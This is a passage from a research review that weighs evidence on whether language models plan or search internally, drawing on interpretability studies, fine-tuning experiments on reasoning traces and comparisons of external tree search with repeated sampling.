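The evidence for language models is thinner. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes the second line of a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it". Features representing "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The model normally ended that line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, it wrote a line ending with "habit" instead, and when they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led naturally to "green".

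The model therefore planned only in the limited sense that a representation of the last word shaped the words before it. This meets Hanna and Ameisen's standard for planning and goes slightly beyond it, because two candidates were active at once. But the experiment doesn't show that the model worked out how each line would go and rejected one because it failed. A list of suitable rhymes, with one ranked first, would produce the same result. The results for open models in *Where's the Plan?* also showed that the finding isn't general. Anthropic has not published enough about Haiku's training data for us to know whether it included search traces.

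In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) looked for strategic representations in language models trained on noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). The game has only 5,478 legal positions, so a program can work out the best moves in all of them. Nagar and Tan used GRPO to train three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, without any example traces. Before training, the models chose a best move in 0.4 to 8 per cent of positions, even when a program forced them to use the right answer format. After training, they did so in 27 to 76 per cent, depending on the model and how the board was presented.

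The researchers then compared activations before and after training. In the middle layers of the best model, positions became much more clearly grouped by how far the game had progressed, with the measure of separation rising from 274 to 2,330. Separation by strategic situation, such as having to block the opponent, rose only from 82 to 194. Before training, probes already identified whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed with perfect accuracy. They were less accurate for strategic situations and symmetries, and training hardly changed that.

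Nagar and Tan conclude that the models had learned to make more use of explicit information in the prompt, but had not developed higher-level reasoning. Other results fit this view. When the prompt drew the board with text characters instead of describing it in sentences, the best model's accuracy fell from 73 to 44 per cent. When positions were rotations or reflections of one another, it chose corresponding moves only a little more than half the time.

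The study is weaker evidence against search. The researchers read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. They acknowledge that they could not have detected search in the model's written text or in later passes while it was writing. The game also requires little search. In many positions, a player can choose well by completing a line when possible and otherwise blocking the opponent, which requires looking only at the current board.

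The researchers ran one test at the point where the model gives its answer. They took pairs of similar boards with different best moves and replaced the activations for one board with those for the other. At layer 25 of 28, this made the model choose the other board's best move in 66 of 100 pairs, compared with 10 without the replacement. At layers 13, 17 and 21, it had no effect. The information that determines the move therefore reaches the answer token in the late layers, but the test doesn't show how the model produced it. To find a search, researchers would need to repeat the test on tokens earlier in the written reasoning, using boards where an attractive move loses two turns later. They could then check whether the model represents the losing reply and whether removing that representation makes it choose the bad move.

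## How far large reasoning models still depend on exploration at inference

Developers now use large reasoning models for problems much harder than noughts and crosses. These are pretrained language models whose further training, usually on long traces and with RLVR, makes them write at length before they answer. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared such models with ordinary ones across seven model families. Self-correction appeared in roughly 21 to 55 per cent of the reasoning models' responses and in 3 to 15 per cent of the ordinary models'. Hypothesis testing showed a similar gap, although planning was about equally common in both on MATH-500. Reasoning models clearly write more exploration, but these counts don't measure how much of it they need.

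### What other models learn from long traces

If exploration is what makes long traces useful, models fine-tuned on traces with more of it should do better. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, compared traces by two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b, for the same 500,000 or so mathematics problems. They used only traces that reached the correct answer, and fine-tuned four models on each set. These are the average scores on five mathematics benchmarks, in per cent:

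| Fine-tuned model | DeepSeek-R1 traces | gpt-oss traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4 | 62.7 |

The gpt-oss traces worked better for every model, although the models fitted the DeepSeek traces more closely, with a training loss of 0.2 to 0.3 compared with about 0.6 for the gpt-oss traces. The DeepSeek traces contain more routine tokens, such as simple sums, which are easy to predict and lower the average loss. As with Patel's cryptarithms, a low loss did not indicate a good result. Neither longer training nor a higher limit on answer length closed the gap between the two sets of traces.

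Another language model labelled the steps in the traces. In the DeepSeek traces, 33.3 per cent of steps proposed a new idea or approach, compared with 22.5 per cent in the gpt-oss traces. DeepSeek also moved more often from one proposal to the next without working out the first. Checking and backtracking together made up less than 5 per cent of the steps in either set. Qwen3-8B learned to do the same from the DeepSeek traces, jumping between proposals and sometimes proposing an approach it had already found to be a dead end.

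The two sets of traces differ in other ways too, so Li and colleagues also varied the amount of branching within the DeepSeek set. They ranked the traces by the share of steps containing words such as "perhaps" or "alternatively", and retrained two of the models on different parts of the set:

| DeepSeek traces used | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B, up to 96,000 tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
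| All | 57.4 | 49.5 | 54.9 |
| Without the 20 per cent that branch most | 59.4 | 51.2 | 58.0 |
| The half that branches least | 59.6 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
| The half that branches most | 56.2 | 48.3 | 50.5 |
| Without the longest 20 per cent | 54.5 | 44.4 | 48.4 |

Every subset with less branching beat the full set, and every subset with more did worse. The gains were at most 3.6 points. For Qwen3-8B, the best subset closed about 40 per cent of the gap between the DeepSeek and gpt-oss traces. The rest of the gap may come from the remaining branching or from something else about DeepSeek's writing.

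These results are not a simple case against exploration, because removing the longest traces (last row) did far more harm than removing the most branching ones did good. However, long traces probably tend to belong to hard problems, which disappeared from the training set along with them. The measure of branching depends on how densely the signal words occur, so a trace can abandon many attempts and still rank low if it works each one out in detail. The damage seems to come from changing approach without following any approach through, not from following each branch far enough to reject it.

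Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, asked whether a model needs to see the whole trace. They cut the middle out of each long trace, removing about 20 per cent of all tokens in their main experiments, and compared this with keeping only the beginning or only the end. The models learned from 1,000 traces in a set called s1K or 100,000 from OpenThoughts. The scores are averages over AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions:

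| Model and traces | Complete | Beginning only | End only | Beginning and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, s1K | 73.5 | 73.7 | 71.8 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, s1K | 63.9 | 61.0 | 57.0 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, OpenThoughts | 65.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, OpenThoughts | 59.0 | 58.2 | 52.7 | 60.0 |

The models did no worse without the middle steps, but it is less certain that they did better. Most of the improvement in the first row comes from AIME, where it amounts to little more than one of the 30 problems. It also matters which steps are removed, because keeping a random selection lowered the first two scores to 70.9 and 58.2.

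Hwang and colleagues say that the middle of a reasoning trace often consists of repeated checks, backtracking and unnecessary elaboration. When they removed parts of finished traces and had a model answer again, removing the middle changed the answers least. This result is weak evidence that the middle is redundant, because the end of a trace usually includes the results reached in the middle. A model can read the answer from the end even if it needed the middle to find it.

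The same idea worked in reinforcement learning. The researchers let the model write complete attempts but excluded the middle 20 per cent of each from the GRPO update. The average score rose from 51.2 to 52.4 per cent for Qwen3-1.7B and from 25.8 to 34.5 per cent for its base version. The base version's gain came mostly from MATH-500. A model may not need to learn from the middle of a trace, but these models still wrote that part when they solved problems.

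### Answers that come early and answers that come late

A model that reasons at length might already have its answer at the start and use the rest of the text to justify it. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, tested this by stopping the model after each sentence of its reasoning and making it answer at once. The table shows how often the answer stayed the same from beginning to end, and how much of the reasoning came after the last change. Both figures leave out changes that lasted only a few sentences. The first four rows are for Qwen3-4B, and the last three are for harder benchmarks:

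| Questions | Answer never changed (per cent) | Reasoning after the last change (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a software tool | 98.8 | 56.6 |
| Multiple choice | 67.0 | 43.1 |
| Writing a query for a search tool | 63.0 | 44.7 |
| Mathematics with numerical answers | 23.5 | 51.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 48.9 | 67.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 43.8 | 59.8 |
| AIME 2026 | 27.2 | 32.9 |

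Datta and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B's answer changed on only 32 per cent of questions. That average depends heavily on the mix of tasks, because it includes 1,000 questions about choosing a tool, where the answer almost never changed, and only 500 mathematics problems, where it changed about three quarters of the time. Leaving out the reasoning lowered Qwen3-4B's score by about 15 points on multiple choice and 60 on mathematics.

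An early answer is not always a sign of an easy question. On Humanity's Last Exam, only 5.2 per cent of the final answers were right, yet nearly half never changed. On at least 43 per cent of the questions, then, the model started with a wrong answer and kept it. It might have needed more exploration there, or it might have lacked the knowledge to recognise a better answer. (The AIME figures are rough, because the percentages suggest a sample of only 11 or 22 problems.)

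Text written after the answer last changes isn't necessarily wasted either, because it may check the answer, and nobody knows in advance whether a check will find an error. Datta and colleagues trained a probe to predict from the model's activations whether the current answer was final. Stopping when the probe predicted that it was saved Qwen3-4B about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by less than two points. Stopping earlier reduced accuracy more. On mathematics, a probe trained on all the tasks saved 861 tokens, or 42 per cent of the reasoning, but accuracy fell by 7.7 points.

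On hard mathematics problems, a larger model reached its answers late in its reasoning. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning on AIME 2024 at different points and made it answer immediately. It solved 13.3 per cent of the problems with a quarter of its reasoning text, 33.3 per cent with half and 60.0 per cent with three quarters. Removing all the text lowered its accuracy by 82 points. The shortened texts contained the answer in 15.8, 38.3 and 68.3 per cent of cases, so the model could give few answers that it had not already written down. If it had settled most answers early and explained them later, it could have given them after a quarter of the text.

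Larger models relied on writing out their reasoning no less than smaller ones did. On MATH-500, He and colleagues tested models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Without written reasoning, the largest model solved the most problems, about a third, but every model's score fell by between 52 and 60 points.

They also shuffled the sentences in the finished reasoning, which changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. This shows only that the model can find the sentence containing the answer. The order may still have been essential while the model was writing the reasoning, and in the fine-tuning experiments with damaged traces, shuffling the steps removed the entire benefit.

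Two other results suggest that the content of the text matters, not just its length. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* reports that Qwen3-0.6B became much more accurate when it could read part of the reasoning by a stronger model, GPT-OSS-20B, on the same problem. Wolf and colleagues had reasoning models continue from different points in their own attempts at AIME 2025 problems. In successful attempts, the chance of reaching the right answer generally rose as the reasoning progressed. Passages of self-correction sometimes lowered it and sometimes raised it sharply. We would not expect such large jumps if self-correction were only a habit of style.

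### Needing written steps without needing search

Switching reasoning off removes ordinary calculation along with any search, so a large drop in score doesn't show that the model was searching. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) compared three models with and without a chain of thought. Using one raised scores by an average of 60.6 points on the school math problems of GSM8K and 60.5 on the harder problems of MATH, but only 3.2 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. GSM8K problems need several calculations in a row and very little trial and error, yet the models gained as much on them as on MATH.

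In an even clearer example, He and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B a list of rotations and a table showing how each rotation changes an object's orientation, and asked for the final orientation. With four rotations, the model was right 62 per cent of the time when it could write before answering and at most 3 per cent when it could not. The task requires no search, since the model only has to look up one result after another.

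Their theorems explain why such tasks need writing. Each forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so for some sequential tasks no model can stay accurate on ever longer inputs unless it writes more as the inputs grow. Their small models trained to answer without writing could follow about 8 steps with two layers, about 30 with four and about 110 with eight. Because the theorems' limit applies only as inputs get longer, a large model might still do a modest search in its activations.

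Some of the dependence on writing out steps comes from training. On a task equivalent to adding numbers modulo 60, small models that had learned without written steps succeeded even with 128 numbers. Models that had learned to write the steps did no better than chance when He and colleagues removed them, although a single pass can solve the task. This fits Qin and colleagues' explanation of why full traces can hold a model back. A large reasoning model that does much worse without the text therefore relies on it now, but might still learn to do without it.

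Recent models also gain from reasoning on tasks with no obvious search. In *AstroAlertBench* (2026), reasoning raised the scores of Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-397B by 7 to 12 points when they sorted astronomical observations into five classes. But on simple character operations, *SyntaxBench* (2026) found that reasoning made practically no difference for Gemma4-31B and lowered Qwen3.6-27B's score.

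### Look-ahead in a board game

A board game comes closer to isolating search, because researchers can see which moves the model considered. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses four-in-a-row, a two-player game on a 4×9 board where, unlike in Connect Four, a piece can go on any empty square. The researchers ran a tournament among 27 models and turned 9,696 reasoning traces from 14 of them into search trees, using GPT-5 to list the moves and replies considered in each trace.

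Models with larger trees won more games. The most useful comparison is between two settings of GPT-OSS-120B with the same weights, because the model wrote larger trees and won more often when it had more room to reason. This is good evidence that extra reasoning helps in a game that requires search, though the model could also have used the extra text to read the board more carefully.

The number of first moves a model considered predicted its success, and the depth of its look-ahead did not improve the prediction after the researchers controlled for this. On average, the models' deepest lines were between 1 and 3.5 moves long, counting both players' moves, compared with estimates of 4 to 6 for people. Chen and colleagues then tried to predict each choice from the tree. For every model, a rule that judged only the position right after each candidate move predicted choices better than one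 that also used the later replies. When only one of the two rules was right, it was the first rule 1,236 times and the second 512 times.

They also edited the traces of three models and had the models choose again. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32 to 60 per cent of turns, while deleting the longest discussion of a rejected move changed it in about 1 per cent or less. When they put back only the paragraphs about the chosen move and its immediate consequences, the choice changed in no more than 4.5 per cent of turns. Adding the deeper look-ahead made almost no further difference.

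Chen and colleagues conclude that the models write deep look-ahead but don't act on it. The first deletion shows that the choice depends on the text, but the edits are a weaker test of whether it depends on the deeper lines. A paragraph about the immediate move may already contain a verdict that the model reached by looking further ahead, so restoring the paragraph also restores that verdict. Deep search is also often most useful for rejecting a tempting move. When the researchers deleted the whole discussion of a rejected move, they removed the reasons for considering it along with the reasons against it. A better test would keep the attractive first impression and delete only the later reply that refutes it. If the model then chose the bad move, that would show that the deeper search had affected its choice.

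### What external search and repeated sampling still add

Much of the work on external search goes back to Tree of Thoughts, from 2023. In this method, a model proposes next steps and rates the resulting partial solutions, and a program continues from the best ones. In the paper's experiments on Game of 24, GPT-4 solved 74 per cent of the puzzles this way, compared with 4 per cent with an ordinary chain of thought. GPT-4 had not learned to write long searches, so a bad first step in a chain of thought usually ruined the attempt. A reasoning model can return to an earlier step and try another within its own text, which leaves less for an outside program to do.

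In their survey, Wei and colleagues find that tree search is most effective when a program can reliably check the result, as in programming or mathematics. They report gains of 10 to 40 per cent over greedy decoding, in which the model writes a single answer from its most likely tokens. But a typical search in mathematics makes 16 to 128 trial runs per problem, so it uses much more computation than greedy decoding. We can't tell from these gains whether tree search beats the same amount of independent sampling. For written search, that comparison had opposite results on Countdown and Sudoku. Wei and colleagues call for a standard way of reporting computation so that such results can be compared.

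According to *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (2026), Snell and colleagues found in 2024 that when a program used a scoring model to guide its search and adapted the search to each problem, it needed about a quarter of the extra computation that best-of-n needed.

Astorga, Seedat and van der Schaar (2026), in *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces*, compared several kinds of search with the same budget. Their tasks include the knapsack problem, where the aim is to choose the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct proposed the steps. A program ran either Monte Carlo tree search or beam search, which keeps only the best few partial solutions at each stage. The program could also reject steps that broke the rules and merge responses that made the same move in different words. These are the results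 on four kinds of problem, before any training:

| Procedure | Legal solutions (per cent) | Optimal solutions (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo tree search, with rule check and merging | 72.8 | 10.9 |
| Monte Carlo tree search, with neither | 19.8 | 4.8 |
| Beam search, with rule check and merging | 53.3 | 7.8 |
| Beam search, with neither | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| Sequential method | 19.8 | 4.6 |

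Without the two additions, Monte Carlo tree search did no better than the sequential method, and beam search did worse. Most of the benefit came from the rule check. When the researchers removed only that, the share of optimal solutions from Monte Carlo tree search fell to 3.7 per cent. Outside information about which steps were legal helped the model much more than the way the program organised the search.

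Astorga and colleagues then made training data by running the search on 1,000 knapsack problems at each of four difficulty levels and keeping the best solution found for each problem. They fine-tuned the model on the steps in those solutions. In the same search, the fine-tuned model found many more high-value solutions to the hardest problems than the original model did. A model trained with an exact solver's help was only slightly better. Fine-tuning on search results therefore made further search more productive rather than redundant.

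Ni and colleagues had found nearly the opposite with Tree of Thoughts on Countdown, probably because that method relies on the model's own ratings. In the knapsack search, a program scores the finished solutions, so the model only has to propose good steps.

Another of their experiments shows how much repeated sampling can add after training. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had to solve four-step knapsack problems with no outside search. Before training, it found a near-optimal solution 3.0 per cent of the time in one attempt and 17.2 per cent of the time in eight. The researchers then trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding each step according to the best result still reachable from it. This raised the rates to 19.2 and 50.0 per cent. The trained model succeeded slightly more often in one attempt than the original did in eight, but allowing it eight attempts still more than doubled its success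 rate.

On a second task, assigning people to roles, these step rewards did no better than a reward for the final result when the model had one attempt, and did worse when it had eight (36.7 per cent compared with 44.9). The narrowing behind the pass@k dispute might explain this. Both experiments use small models that do not reason at length, so the size of the gains may differ for large reasoning models.

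In *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense* (2026), external search with older models of 8 and 70 billion parameters clearly beat a majority vote over several attempts by the reasoning model GPT-OSS-120B. The paper takes this as a sign that a well-designed search algorithm may be a more efficient route to reasoning than fine-tuning. But the comparison changes both the model and the method, so we don't know what the same search would add to GPT-OSS-120B. The paper acknowledges that adding it would be hard because step-by-step search doesn't fit easily with the way reasoning models write.

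More external search also stops helping if the model keeps proposing similar ideas. In *Idea Search* (2026), a tree search for methods to solve scientific tasks stopped improving after about 300 nodes, at an average score of 0.678. When the researchers supplied varied ideas, the search passed that level by about 500 nodes, and the best version averaged 0.712. The limit seems to have been the range of the model's own proposals rather than the amount of search. Gu and colleagues found similar repetition in successive attempts at one problem.

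Recent results in mathematics show what reasoning models can do, but not how much exploration it takes. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that in October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. A single prompt means that nobody guided the model step by step, but the model may still have written out a very long search or made many parallel attempts to reach each result.
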